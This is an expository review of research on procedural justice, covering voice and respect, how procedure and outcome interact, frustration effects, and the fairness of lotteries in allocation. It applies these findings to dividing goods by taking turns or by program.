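It is hard to tell from surveys whether seeing a procedure as fair leads people to trust an authority, or the other way round. Someone who wins a case may remember the judge as polite, and someone who already trusts the police may notice courtesy that others miss. *In the Eyes of the Beholder?* (Brockner and Bianchi, 2010) reports that when people were given identical information about a procedure, the more trusting ones judged it fairer. *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith, 2020) follows 1,354 young offenders through seven rounds of interviews. Their views of police legitimacy depended largely on their earlier views, and the researchers could not tell whether fair policing improved them.

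Tyler's experiments show a sign of the same problem. In the abortion case, agreement with the recommendation accounted for about 6% of the variation in how fair people thought the procedure was, almost as much as the balance of the committee (7%). In later experiments, reported in *The relationship of the outcome and procedural fairness* (Tyler, 1996), people judged procedures before or after learning the result. Those who knew the result meant the same thing by a fair procedure, but they gave their judgment of the procedure less weight when they evaluated the decision-maker.

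The best way to answer the objection is to randomise separately how people are treated and what result they get. Smith, Tyler and colleagues did this in two experiments with Berkeley students, reported in *The Self-Relevant Implications of the Group-Value Model* (1998). They also randomised whether the authority came from Berkeley or from its rival, Stanford. If respect matters because people learn from it where they stand in the group, it should matter less when it comes from an outsider.

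In the first experiment, 117 students took a test of social perception. A graduate student either marked all fifteen answers and offered to discuss them, or said she had no time, looked at one page and wrote down a score. The score was 97% or 43%, chosen at random. Students then rated how much others respected them, from 1 to 7. With a Berkeley grader, the average was 5.36 after good treatment and 4.64 after bad. With a Stanford grader, the averages were 4.70 and 4.96, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

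The second experiment used a computer game about office work. A supervisor whom the students never met answered their messages politely or rudely, and gave them more or fewer points than average. Among students given fewer points, those with a rude Berkeley supervisor felt less respected than those with a polite one (5.25 against 5.85). When the supervisor was from Stanford, rudeness unexpectedly made students feel more respected (6.30 against 5.41). Smith and colleagues suggest that the students may have found it easy to dismiss a rude outsider, or even to react against him. Among students given more points than average, the supervisor's rudeness made no reliable difference to how respected they felt.

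These experiments are good evidence that treatment can change how respected people feel even when it is unrelated to their results. They don't fully answer the objection, because results also affected how people judged the treatment. Students who got more points rated the supervisor's conduct about one point higher on a seven-point scale, while politeness raised the rating by about 1.75. According to the theory, respect from one's own group also raises self-esteem, but treatment had no reliable effect on self-esteem in either experiment.

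Smith and colleagues didn't measure whether students accepted their results. Nivette and van der Vegt (2025), in *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance*, measured something closer to acceptance, willingness to comply, by describing a traffic stop to 2,003 American adults. Respectful treatment made the police seem more legitimate but did not make people more willing to comply. In an earlier version, *Evaluating the causal mechanisms to police legitimacy and compliance* (2024), they reported that some people would obey an officer they disagreed with because they feared for their safety. They also found confounding factors that weaken the causal case for legitimacy. Fear matters much less when friends divide furniture, so respect might have more influence on acceptance there, but we can't tell from a study of traffic stops.

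### When nobody is in charge, or a program is

When three friends divide four items, only the friends themselves represent the group, so group-value theory implies that each will look for signs of standing in how the other two behave. Taking turns provides some of these signs, because everyone has to wait while each person chooses, but it also creates opportunities for insult. If two of the friends settle the order without asking the third, or sigh while she decides, she should find the division less fair even if she gets the same items she would have got otherwise. Research by Lind, Tyler and Huo supports the general idea that respect matters without a third party, but the students they studied were thinking about arguments and negotiations, not taking turns picking goods.

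The theory also implies that respect should matter more between friends than between strangers. Lind and colleagues told some students that the other person in the imagined dispute was a close friend and told others it was a casual acquaintance. This did not reliably change how fair the procedures seemed. Lind and colleagues did not report whether the closeness of the relationship changed the weight students gave to standing, which would have tested the idea more directly.

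People can consider a program neutral because it can apply the same rule to everyone. But it has no good intentions towards the friends and does not regard them as members of a group. If people react only to the program, typing in point values should not make them feel more valued, and much of the benefit of being heard should disappear.

Neutrality might make up for some of this. Ståhl and colleagues (2008), in *Reactions to outgroup authorities' decisions*, found that a fair procedure made people more willing to accept an outsider's decision, but only when the outsider had a reputation for being unbiased. A program might benefit in the same way if people see it as an impartial outsider. It may also attract less suspicion than human decision-makers do. In an experiment by van Prooijen, van den Bos and colleagues (2006), in *How do people react to negative procedures?*, people reacted worst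 to having no say when another participant had a say and the groups involved gave them reason to suspect bias. A program that asks everyone for the same numbers gives people less reason to suspect bias.

People may also consider who chose the program. Friends who agree to use a website have consulted each other as equals. An employee whose manager used to discuss the holiday schedule with her and now sends a link to a form may feel that the firm no longer has time for her. Group-value theory would then predict opposite reactions to the same program and the same division, depending on who introduced the program and why.

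None of these experiments tested the predictions about programs, although Smith and colleagues came close by accident. The supervisor in their second experiment was a set of prewritten messages. Eight students asked the supervisor a direct question, such as whether he was human, and got no direct answer. Four of them later said they had suspected a program. The researchers sensibly left all eight out of the analysis, because they were studying how people react to other people. Eight students would also have been too few to show much.

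## How procedure and outcome combine in a judgement of fairness

Someone who receives a share usually knows a little about both the share and the procedure, and has to form one opinion from them. Early theorists disagreed about how closely the fairness of an outcome is connected to the fairness of the procedure. According to Bobocel and Gosse, Leventhal thought that how fair people find an outcome depends on how fair they find the procedure. Thibaut and Walker considered the two independent in fact, since a court can convict a guilty person after a badly run trial, but they accepted that people may not separate them in their minds.

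### Judging a share by the procedure

Fairness heuristic theory, which Lind, Kees van den Bos and others developed in the 1990s, explains why the procedure might affect how people judge the outcome. People usually need a comparison to judge whether an outcome is fair, and they often don't have one. An employee who gets a 3% raise can't tell whether it is fair unless she knows what her colleagues got, and many employers keep that secret. But she does know whether her manager asked for her views first. According to the theory, she will treat the fairness of the procedure as a clue to the fairness of the raise. This is a sensible rule of thumb (a heuristic) as long as fair procedures usually lead to fair outcomes.

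If the theory is right, the procedure should matter less once people know what others received. In *How do I judge my outcome...*, Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997) gave some participants a voice and others none, and varied whether participants knew another person's outcome. Voice made people judge their own outcome more favourably, but mainly when they didn't know what the other person had received.

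When people judge whether an outcome is fair, knowing what someone else got is more useful than knowing what to expect. A worker who expected €100 and gets €80 knows that she is disappointed, but not whether €100 would have been fair. In later experiments, van den Bos, Wilke and colleagues (1998) found that the procedure strongly affected how people judged outcomes that were better or worse than they had expected, but had a weaker effect when people could compare their outcome with another person's.

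This complicates Hosseini's question, because when three people take turns in the same room, each sees what the others take. Person 2 watches person 1 leave with items A and C, which are worth 16 points to person 2, and goes home with D, worth 8. The theory predicts that the procedure will matter rather little when people can compare shares so easily. A website could also show everyone all the shares, or it could show each person only their own, leaving them little besides the procedure to judge by. An experiment that compares taking turns with a program therefore needs to give both groups the same information about other people's shares. Otherwise it may just measure the effect of that information.

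The order in which people learn about the procedure and the outcome also affects their judgement of fairness. Van den Bos and colleagues (1997), in *Procedural and Distributive Justice*, varied whether the procedure was accurate, whether the outcome was favourable, and whether participants heard about the procedure or the outcome first. Whichever they heard about first had more influence on what they considered fair.

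*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) describes four Dutch studies by this group, each with about 80 students, who either imagined applying for a job they badly wanted or took an estimation test. When students learned about the procedure before the outcome, it had a large effect on their reactions to bad outcomes and a smaller one on their reactions to good outcomes. When they learned about it after the outcome, it had a moderate effect on reactions to bad outcomes and none on reactions to good ones.

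People who take turns go through the procedure before they know their final share. Users of a website may see their share first and read about the method later, if at all. This difference in order alone could make the procedure matter more to people who take turns.

### Judging the procedure by the share

People also judge a procedure more favourably when they consider its outcome fair, which is called the fair outcome effect. This may partly explain why the students whom Smith and colleagues gave more points judged the supervisor's conduct more favourably.

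Fairness heuristic theory predicts that people will rely most on their outcome to judge a procedure when they know little about the procedure itself. In *What are we talking about when we talk about no-voice procedures?*, Van den Bos (1999) tested this prediction in two experiments. Some participants were told explicitly that they would have no chance to give their opinion, while others were told nothing about it. Those who were told nothing relied heavily on their outcome when they judged the procedure. Those who were explicitly denied a say relied on it less, because they already had a reason to call the procedure unfair.

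Someone who doesn't know how a program divides goods is in much the same position as the participants who heard nothing. If the theory applies, people will tend to call the program fair when their share is good and unfair when it is bad. Explaining the method should weaken this tendency, but it won't necessarily make the program more popular. What people learn about the method may be unfavorable, as it was for van den Bos's participants who learned that they had no say.

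### Why process matters most when the outcome is bad

A procedure's fairness usually affects people's reactions more when the outcome is bad. Brockner and Wiesenfeld collected relevant studies and found this pattern in 45 independent samples. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

A short equation can describe the pattern. Let P be 1 if the procedure is fair and 0 if it is unfair, and let O be 1 if the outcome is good and 0 if it is bad. R is a person's reaction, such as their satisfaction or their trust in the decision-maker:

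R = b0 + b1P + b2O − b3PO

Here b0 is the reaction to a bad outcome from an unfair procedure. A fair procedure adds b1 when the outcome is bad, and a good outcome adds b2 when the procedure is unfair. The last term applies only when the procedure is fair and the outcome is good, because PO is otherwise zero. It makes the combined benefit of the two smaller than b1 + b2.

Suppose that b0 = 2, b1 = 3, b2 = 3.5 and b3 = 2.5. These numbers are invented for illustration.

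| | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Gain from a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair procedure | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Fair procedure | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Gain from a fair procedure | 3 | 0.5 | |

In the table, a fair procedure adds 3 points to people's reaction to a bad outcome but only 0.5 to their reaction to a good one. The outcome also matters less when the procedure is fair, since a good outcome then adds 1 point instead of 3.5. A researcher who ignored the interaction, with equal numbers of people in each cell, would report that a fair procedure adds 1.75 points, which is too low for people who got a bad outcome and too high for people who got a good one.

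In the division of the four items, person 2 gets 8 points out of 30, less than a third, while persons 1 and 3 get 16 and 11. If the interaction applies, the procedure should matter mostly to person 2. With the illustrative numbers, an experimenter who averaged all three people's ratings would find an effect of about 1.3 rating points and miss that it was 3 for person 2.

The studies in the review cover very different situations. Schaubroeck, May and Brown studied 173 salaried employees at a factory that had frozen pay for a year. Half attended workshops where they learned that senior managers had considered employees' concerns and applied the freeze impartially. Among those who did not attend, the employees hurt most by the freeze trusted the company least and felt least committed to it. Among those who attended, hardship made no difference to trust or commitment. In an experiment by Jerald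 Greenberg, 102 students did clerical work and then had a chance to steal money. They stole the most when the experimenter had both underpaid them and used an unfair procedure.

The maximum on a rating scale could explain the interaction between procedure and outcome in some results, but probably not in most. If people who win after an unfair trial already give nearly the highest rating, a fair trial can't raise it much further. This happened in a mock trial that Stephen LaTour published in 1978, where the average on one nine-point measure after an unfair procedure was 8.83 for winners and 1.45 for losers. But on another measure in the same study, winners averaged only 5.25 after an unfair procedure, and the interaction still appeared. Brockner and Wiesenfeld checked the other studies that reported averages and found that ratings were rarely close to the top.

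Their review is better evidence that the pattern is common than that it is large. They decided against combining the results into one estimate (a meta-analysis) because the studies measured too many different things. Their main table includes only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure. Some found it on only a few of the measures tested. A study of employee discipline, for example, found 5 of 18 possible interactions. A footnote lists several studies that found no interaction and three that found the reverse, with the outcome mattering more after a fair procedure. Many earlier researchers had never tested for an interaction, so nobody knows how often they would have found one. Grootelaar and van den Bos (2018) found the interaction in Dutch cases about motoring fines but not in criminal cases heard by a single judge.

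The pay freeze also shows why it is hard to say what causes the interaction, since at least four theories can explain it:

- Self-interest: employees expect fair managers to treat them well in future, so one bad year matters less.
- Group-value theory: fair treatment has already shown employees that the firm respects them, so they put less weight on money.
- Referent cognitions theory, which Folger proposed: people resent a bad outcome when they can easily imagine that a proper procedure would have given them a better one. A good explanation for the freeze makes this harder to imagine.
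- Attribution theory: a bad outcome makes people look for its cause, and an unfair procedure gives them somebody to blame.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld think each theory fits some cases better than others. Self-interest explains the findings in a factory but not in most laboratory experiments, where participants won't deal with the experimenter again. Folger's theory explains anger at whoever made the decision better than it explains why people rate the outcome itself as fairer.

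All four theories assume that people look for an explanation when something bad or unexpected happens. Brockner and Wiesenfeld therefore predict a weaker interaction among people who expect unfairness, such as employees of a company known for it.

### When a fair process makes failure hurt more

The pattern reverses when people rate themselves. A student who fails a test can blame the examiner if the marking was careless, but if it was thorough, she has to consider that she may not be very good at the subject. A student who passes has more reason to be proud if the marking was thorough. The outcome therefore affects self-esteem more when the procedure is fair. In the equation, the sign before the last term changes from minus to plus.

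In an experiment by Holly Schroth and Pri Shah, students took what they believed was a test of managerial potential, got good or bad results, and heard that the assessment procedure was either fair or unfair. The result affected their ratings of fairness more after an unfair procedure, but affected their ratings of their own self-esteem more after a fair one. Stephen Gilliland found a similar effect on confidence among 270 students who applied for a real temporary job. A selection test that closely matched the work made successful applicants more confident that they could do the job, but made rejected applicants less confident.

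Students are used to tests, so Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002), in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, looked for the effect at work. They asked 276 police officers in a northeastern US city to recall a recent encounter with another officer. The officers rated how well it had turned out for them, how fairly the other officer had behaved, and their own self-esteem, all on nine-point scales. Outcome ratings were reliably related to self-esteem only among officers who reported fair treatment.

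The relationship was weak. By a rough calculation from the published figures, each extra point for the outcome went with about 0.16 points more self-esteem when treatment was much fairer than average, and about 0.02 points more when it was much less fair. Outcome, treatment and their interaction together explained only 3% of the variation in self-esteem. This isn't surprising, because the questions were about officers' general satisfaction with themselves, which one encounter is unlikely to change much. The survey also doesn't establish cause, since confident officers may remember their encounters differently. But further studies by Brockner and colleagues support the explanation. They found that people used the fairness of a procedure to judge how responsible they were for their outcomes.

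This complicates the advice that managers can protect employees' self-esteem by giving them bad news fairly. Fairness may preserve employees' trust in the company but make them feel worse about themselves. This also seems to conflict with group-value theory, which holds that respectful treatment should raise self-esteem. Both ideas can be right if people take reassurance about their standing from respect and learn about their ability from an accurate assessment. A manager who listens carefully before refusing an employee a promotion gives them both the reassurance and the assessment.

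A fair procedure sometimes makes a bad outcome seem worse. In three experiments that van den Bos, Bruins and colleagues published in 1999, people competed for positions in a simulated organisation. Those who felt strongly evaluated reacted worse to a bad position after an accurate procedure than after an inaccurate one. They judged the outcome more harshly in two of the experiments and were more inclined to protest in the third.

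The reversal probably matters less in dividing furniture than in hiring, because dividing furniture doesn't test anyone's ability. But people who take turns can still blame themselves for a bad result. Someone might pass over the lamp, hoping it will still be there next round, and then watch a roommate take it. If a program had divided the furniture, that person could blame the program instead. If the reversal applies to choices like this, people might consider a bad result fairer when they take turns than when a program decides, and still feel worse about it.

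### Satisfaction with the result and trust in the people

How a decision is made affects some reactions to it more than others. In *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, Folger and Konovsky (1989) surveyed 217 employees of a manufacturing plant about their latest raise. They asked whether the raise was fair and deserved, and asked in detail how the supervisor had decided it, including whether employees could give their side and whether they could appeal. The employees also rated their satisfaction with the raise, their trust in the supervisor and their commitment to the company.

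Folger and Konovsky then calculated how much of the variation in each rating the procedure explained after they had allowed for the fairness of the raise, and the other way round:

| | Procedure | Fairness of the raise |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the raise | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| Trust in the supervisor | 25.0% | 0.5% |
| Commitment to the company | 10.9% | 2.2% |

The fairness of the raise explained about twice as much of the variation in satisfaction as the fairness of the procedure did. For trust and commitment, the procedure explained far more than the raise, whose contribution could be due to chance.

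Folger and Konovsky suggest that a fair raise shows employees no special regard, because they have already earned it with their work and any decent employer would pay it. A supervisor who asks for their views and explains the decision does show them respect, because no formula requires the supervisor to do either.

Tyler and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on courts and politics. Folger and Konovsky report a 1985 study by Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw in which the fairness of outcomes explained almost twice as much of people's satisfaction with those outcomes as the fairness of procedures did. In 1981, Tyler and Andrew Caine found that procedures helped to explain people's opinions of political leaders even after accounting for outcomes, while outcomes added nothing after accounting for procedures.

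The figure for trust in the supervisor probably exaggerates the difference. The questions about procedure included whether the supervisor was honest and ethical and showed "a real interest in trying to be fair". Anyone who says yes to those already trusts the supervisor to some extent. Commitment to the company overlaps less with these questions, so it is better evidence. But Folger and Konovsky acknowledge that they surveyed employees at only one time, so it may be that committed employees take a kinder view of how their supervisors make decisions.

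The figure for satisfaction, however, may understate the importance of the procedure. According to fairness heuristic theory, a fair procedure makes people more satisfied partly by making the raise itself seem fair. Folger and Konovsky removed this indirect effect when they controlled for how fair employees thought the raise was. The procedure still explained a significant share of satisfaction, though it did not in a survey of 37 employees elsewhere.

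When people divide goods, how much the procedure seems to matter may therefore depend heavily on what a researcher asks. People who take turns might be hardly more satisfied with their items than people who use a program, but still think better of the others involved. That would matter much more to roommates who have to go on living together than to strangers who will never meet again.

### When people are sure which outcome is right

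Linda Skitka, a social psychologist, argues that procedures have little effect on how fair an outcome seems to people who have a moral conviction about it, meaning that they see one result as right and the other as wrong, not as a matter of preference. In a 2001 study by Skitka and David Houston, people read about a murder defendant who was either executed after a full trial or killed by a vigilante. The trial made the death seem fairer when the defendant's guilt was unclear, but when the defendant was clearly guilty, people considered the death about equally fair either way.

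Fairness heuristic theory is consistent with this result. If people use the procedure as a clue when they can't judge the outcome directly, they have little need for it when they already know, or think they know, what the outcome should be.

Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They followed American opinion on the case of Elián González, a young Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami wanted to keep him there and whose father wanted him back in Cuba. Among people with strong moral convictions about the case, those convictions predicted how fair they thought the result was, but their earlier opinion of the authorities' procedures did not.

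Jaime Napier and Tyler reanalysed Skitka's data in 2008 and concluded that procedures still mattered to people with moral convictions. Tyler's phone experiment about abortion also provides some evidence for this, since open hearings and a balanced committee increased support for politicians about equally among people who agreed and disagreed with them. But people can disagree about abortion funding without having a moral conviction about it, and Tyler did not measure conviction separately. The evidence fits a weaker version of Skitka's claim, that conviction reduces the influence of procedures but doesn't always remove it.

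*Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), a law review article, distinguishes a legal system's legitimacy, which comes from fair procedures, from its moral credibility, which comes from just results. The article recommends that legal systems pursue both, but put moral credibility first in the uncommon cases where they can effectively pursue only one. Skitka's results give one reason to agree, since politeness in court may not make much difference to people who are certain that the sentence is wrong.

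Few people have moral convictions about who gets the sofa, but they may well have them about an inheritance if one sister nursed their mother for ten years or was promised the piano by her. If the heirs then took turns, they would be treating a question as open when that sister considers it settled.

### Voice that never changes anything

Having a say can also leave people more dissatisfied than having none, which Folger and colleagues called the frustration effect. It is most likely when bad outcomes keep coming or when other people confirm that the outcome is unfair. An employee who has asked for a different shift at every monthly meeting for a year, and never got one, may start to see the meetings as a sham. That employee may end up more dissatisfied than a colleague who works the same shifts but was never asked, and so never hoped for a change.

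The experiments in which people valued a say that came too late to matter don't contradict this, because they involved a single decision. The review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld is also only weak evidence against it. Fair procedures usually helped most when outcomes were bad, which is the opposite of frustration, but many of the studies were about one event, such as a verdict or a layoff, and frustration takes time to build up. Researchers have reported frustration much less often than the fair process effect, but fewer of their studies could have detected it.

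People may discount their voice even before an authority has ignored their views. In two experiments, Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (*Procedural justice in authority relations*, 2007) found that voice mattered less to people's judgements of a procedure when their outcomes depended heavily on an authority than when they depended on it less. The researchers suggest that highly dependent people assume the authority may not consider their views.

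Frustration seems a greater risk with a program than with taking turns when people repeatedly divide something, such as household chores. Someone who picks the dishes and leaves the bathroom to a roommate can see that the choice changed the result, but a person who types in points each week and keeps getting the bathroom can't easily tell whether the points made any difference. The points may have prevented something worse, but the person wouldn't know unless the program showed what would have happened otherwise. Going last every week could be just as frustrating, so people who take turns would need to rotate the order.

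### Winning acceptance for bad outcomes

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword because it may keep people content with unjust outcomes. He cites research by Tyler and others in which even criminal defendants given long prison sentences were more satisfied and thought better of the authorities if they believed the decision-makers were honest and unbiased.

The interaction makes this warning more serious. A fair procedure improves reactions most when outcomes are bad, so people who hand out bad outcomes have the most to gain from seeming fair. In the pay freeze study, employees in the workshops heard that managers had made a good-faith effort to consider their concerns, and financial hardship stopped affecting their trust. If that account was true, the trust was reasonable. But employees might react the same way if a less scrupulous company gave the same workshops without making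 the effort. A researcher who looked only at the employees' ratings could not tell the two companies apart.

MacCoun notes that participants in experiments recognise patently bad procedures and outcomes, which suggests that crude attempts to make an unfair result seem fair won't easily fool people. But a skilful manager would avoid being patently unfair, so distrust can be a useful protection. An article in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that when people are uncertain, they rely heavily on how fair officials seem. It also warns against assuming that all distrust of institutions is mistaken.

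Another reply is that judging an outcome by its procedure makes sense, because a manager who listens and checks the facts will usually make better decisions than one who doesn't. The harm comes from procedures that look fair but have no influence on the result. MacCoun's test, which compares believed influence with actual influence, could detect such procedures.

In experiments on fairness heuristic theory, people relied less on the procedure when they knew what others had received. This suggests that an authority that wants to earn acceptance honestly can publish the outcomes. If a judge told the injured plaintiff in MacCoun's story what people with similar injuries usually receive, she would have a better way to judge her settlement than by how it felt to testify.

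## Lotteries and equal chances

People often consider a coin toss a fair way to decide who gets something they can't share, even though nobody gets a say in it and a coin can't show anyone respect. Voice and respect therefore can't be the only things that make a procedure seem fair.

### Two patients and one dose

Suppose Ana and Ben need the same medicine equally badly. A doctor has only one dose, which is useless if split. The doctor can give it to Ana or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Either way, one patient gets the dose and the other gets nothing.

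In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this form against John Harsanyi, who thought that a society should rank its options by the rules of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Ana and Ben have equal needs, so giving the dose to Ana and giving it to Ben are equally good results. Under expected utility, a gamble between two equally good results is as good as either of them, so the toss is no better than giving the dose to Ana. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a chance. If Diamond was right, people who judge options only by who ends up with what are overlooking the value of that chance.

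A defender of expected utility can reply that losing a fair toss and being passed over by the doctor are different results. This saves the theory but largely concedes Diamond's point, because the description of the result now includes the procedure. It also means that somebody must actually toss the coin, just as people must actually place the bets in Rawls's example of pure procedural justice, because Ben gains nothing from hearing that he might have lost a toss anyway.

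In his essay *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome explained what Ben gains from a real toss. According to Broome, people have a claim to a good when others owe it to them, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Ana and Ben have equal claims, so fairness requires satisfying them equally. The doctor could do that by pouring the dose away, which would be perfectly fair but wasteful. A toss avoids the waste and gives both patients an equal chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the medicine. The toss is fairer than picking Ana, but less fair than sharing the dose would be if half a dose worked.

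The main objection is that a chance of a good is not a share of it. Half a sandwich feeds someone a little, but once Ben loses the toss, he is just as ill as if the doctor had picked Ana without a toss. Critics can say that his claim is entirely unsatisfied, and that the toss is valuable instead because it stops the doctor from favouring a friend.

These two explanations lead to different conclusions about a doctor who always treats patients in alphabetical order. That rule also prevents favouritism, but a patient called Zhang never has a chance against one called Adams. If the rule seems less fair than a coin toss, then equal chances matter for reasons beyond preventing favouritism.

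A lottery also prevents favouritism only if the allocator follows its result. Schmidt and Trautmann (2023), in *Implementing (un)fair procedures*, studied allocators who had to give one person more than another, and tested four ways to reduce favouritism, only some of which worked. One was a randomising device that the allocator used in private, and another let the allocator delegate the choice to a public randomising device.

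Broome can agree that a chance does not remove the unfairness, since he offered it only as a substitute. But he then has to explain how good a substitute it is.

### A formula for chances and results

Economists can put a number on this. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combines a concern for equal chances with a concern for equal results:

V = δU(E[x]) + (1 − δ)E[U(x)]

Here x lists what each person gets, U is a score for how good a distribution is, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible results. U(E[x]) is the score for chances, found by averaging what each person might get and then scoring those averages. E[U(x)] is the score for results, found by scoring each possible result and then averaging the scores. The weight on chances is δ, which is between 0 and 1.

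Take a bystander who wants two people to have as much as possible but dislikes gaps between them, so that U is the total minus the gap. There are 10 units to hand out. If one person gets all 10, the total and the gap are both 10, so the score is 0. A coin toss for the 10 units always ends this way, so the second term is 0. But each person gets 5 units on average, and a 5-5 split scores 10, so the toss as a whole scores 10δ.

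| | Average shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One person gets all 10 | 10 and 0 | 0 |
| A draw with chances of 70% and 30% | 7 and 3 | 6δ |
| A fair toss | 5 and 5 | 10δ |
| An equal split | 5 and 5 | 10 |

If δ is 0, the bystander sees no point in tossing a coin, and if δ is 1, a toss is as good as an equal split. If δ is 0.6, the toss scores 6, the same as an equal split of a guaranteed 6 units, so the bystander would give up to 4 of the 10 units to ensure that everyone gets a share. An experimenter could therefore measure δ by asking people for the smallest sum, split equally, that they would accept in place of a toss for 10 units.

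Results still count unless δ is 1. Suppose both people get 10 units if the coin lands heads and neither gets anything if it lands tails. Each still has an even chance of 10 units, but now they win or lose together. This lottery scores 10 whatever δ is.

Once the coin has landed in Ana's favour, giving her the units scores 0 and tossing again scores 10δ, so the formula implies that the bystander should want another toss, and then another. But people who toss coins usually stick to the result. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina argued that this is consistent, because Ben's chance still counts after he has lost. If Machina is right, the formula needs a term for past chances. Trautmann's *Procedural fairness and equality of opportunity* (2023) reviews evidence on whether people stay consistent in this way.

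Saito's own version is about someone with a stake in the result, such as a man who finds one ticket to the Super Bowl and can either go secretly or toss a coin with his brother. His U is his own payoff, minus α for every unit he is behind his brother (envy) or β for every unit he is ahead (guilt). If the ticket counts as one unit and envy hurts more than guilt, he should offer a fair toss when

δ ≥ (1 + α − β) / (α + β)

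and keep the ticket when δ is lower. With α at 0.9 and β at 0.8, for example, he needs a δ of at least 0.65. Since δ can't be more than 1, a man whose β is below 0.5 will never offer a toss, however highly he values equal chances.

Some people choose to leave an allocation to chance. Saito cites an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni in which 60 people could keep a euro, give it to the Red Cross or take an even chance of either. A quarter took the even chance. Under expected utility theory, only someone who likes keeping and giving equally well should do that. But with one euro at stake, some of them may have been indifferent, and if all 60 had chosen at random, about a third would have taken the even chance.

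### Unequal offers from people and from draws

Stronger evidence comes from people who turn money down. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of some money and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. In one version, the proposer had to choose between offering 200 of 2,000 Spanish pesetas and offering 1,800. Responders rejected the offer of 200 only 6% of the time. When the proposer could also have offered an even split, they rejected it 41% of the time.

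Bolton and colleagues then replaced the equal split with a fair draw between the two unequal divisions. Responders again rejected the 200 pesetas 41% of the time. Only one responder in 32 rejected the draw itself, and none had rejected the equal split.

Responders unsurprisingly accepted the draw, which was worth 1,000 pesetas to them on average. Their rejections of the 200 pesetas are more revealing, because they rose just as much when the proposer had passed up a draw as when the proposer had passed up an equal split, even though the draw could have produced the same division they were rejecting. But responders may have been punishing a greedy proposer, in which case the rejections are better evidence of how people react to greed than of what they think of lotteries.

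An earlier version, *Fair Procedures. Evidence from Games Involving Lotteries* (2000), describes a game that avoids this problem because the offer was set by a random draw, leaving no greedy proposer to punish. Responders accepted a lopsided division more readily if it came from a fair draw than from a biased one. This also supports Machina, since responders took account of the chance they had had even though the result was already settled.

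A biased lottery can also affect how people behave afterwards. *Purely procedural preferences* (Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen, 2019) describes studies in which a lottery decided who would be the proposer, usually the more profitable role. After an unfair lottery, proposers offered more than after a fair one, and responders rejected offers they would otherwise have accepted. Drawing lots for the order of picking also assigns better and worse roles, so people might react the same way if they suspect the draw was rigged.

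In an experiment reported in *Parity Promotes Peace*, people competing for something they couldn't divide fought less when they could toss a coin for it. This option reduced fighting more when the two sides were evenly matched, but it didn't eliminate it. People also often avoided fighting when the researchers' theory predicted they would fight.

### Choosing between procedures that pay the same

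People who prefer a fair draw to a biased one may care only about expected payoffs, their own or other people's. Chlaß and colleagues asked whether people still prefer one procedure to another when even the expected payoffs are the same.

They gave pairs of students 200 units, worth €6, to divide. The proposer could either offer 100 units each or keep 20 and give the responder 180. There was no greedy option, so responders had little reason to reject anything. The students might play one of three games:

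- Dictator game: the proposer's choice is final. The responder can agree or disagree, but this has no effect.
- Yes-no game: the responder accepts or rejects the offer without seeing it. A rejection leaves both players with nothing.
- Ultimatum game: the responder sees the offer and then accepts or rejects it.

The 352 students, at the University of Jena in Germany, each compared the ultimatum game with one of the other two. They made decisions for both roles in both games before learning which role they had. Each game had a 50% chance of counting for real money. Students could say which they preferred and offer to pay 5 units (15 cents) to make sure that game counted. They also guessed what other players would do and earned a bonus for correct guesses.

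Chlaß and colleagues concentrated on 140 students who should have been indifferent between two games. The proposers among them offered an equal split in both games and expected responders to accept any offer. The responders accepted any offer and expected an equal split. All of them therefore expected €3 from either game and had no reason to think the other player would be kinder in one than in the other. Even so, 59% preferred one of the games, and 21% were willing to pay for it.

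| Choice | Preferred the alternative | Would pay for it | Preferred the ultimatum game | Would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator or ultimatum game (60 students) | 58% | 25% | 7% | 3% |
| Yes-no or ultimatum game (80 students) | 34% | 14% | 21% | 3% |

Voice is unlikely to explain these preferences, because responders could express agreement or disagreement in all three games, and in the dictator game the proposer never learned what they had said. The students also did not treat each other politely or rudely, since they sat at separate computers and dealt with strangers.

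The dictator game was the most popular alternative, although it gives the responder no power. Many students who preferred it explained that neither player could end up with nothing. Most were proposers, but 7 of the 25 responders also preferred it, which meant giving up a veto they did not intend to use.

Students' opinions of the yes-no game depended more on their role. Among proposers, 18 of 42 preferred it and 4 preferred the ultimatum game. Among responders, 9 of 38 preferred it and 13 preferred the ultimatum game. Chlaß and colleagues suggest that people compare their decision rights with the other player's. In the ultimatum game, the proposer has two possible plans, while the responder has four (accept both offers, reject both, accept only the first, or accept only the second). In the yes-no game, each player has two. If people mind having fewer options than the other player more than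 they mind having more, that would explain why proposers favored the yes-no game more than responders did.

To look for a moral motive, the researchers gave the students a standard test of the arguments they use to judge right and wrong. Proposers who put more weight on equal rights were more likely to prefer the yes-no game, but the same arguments were also associated with preferring the ultimatum game. Chlaß and colleagues can explain both choices, because the yes-no game gives the players equal decision rights and the ultimatum game lets the responder see the offer. But an explanation that fits opposite choices is hard to test, and some of these analyses included only 21 students. Simplicity may also matter, since responders who found the yes-no game simpler were more likely to choose it.

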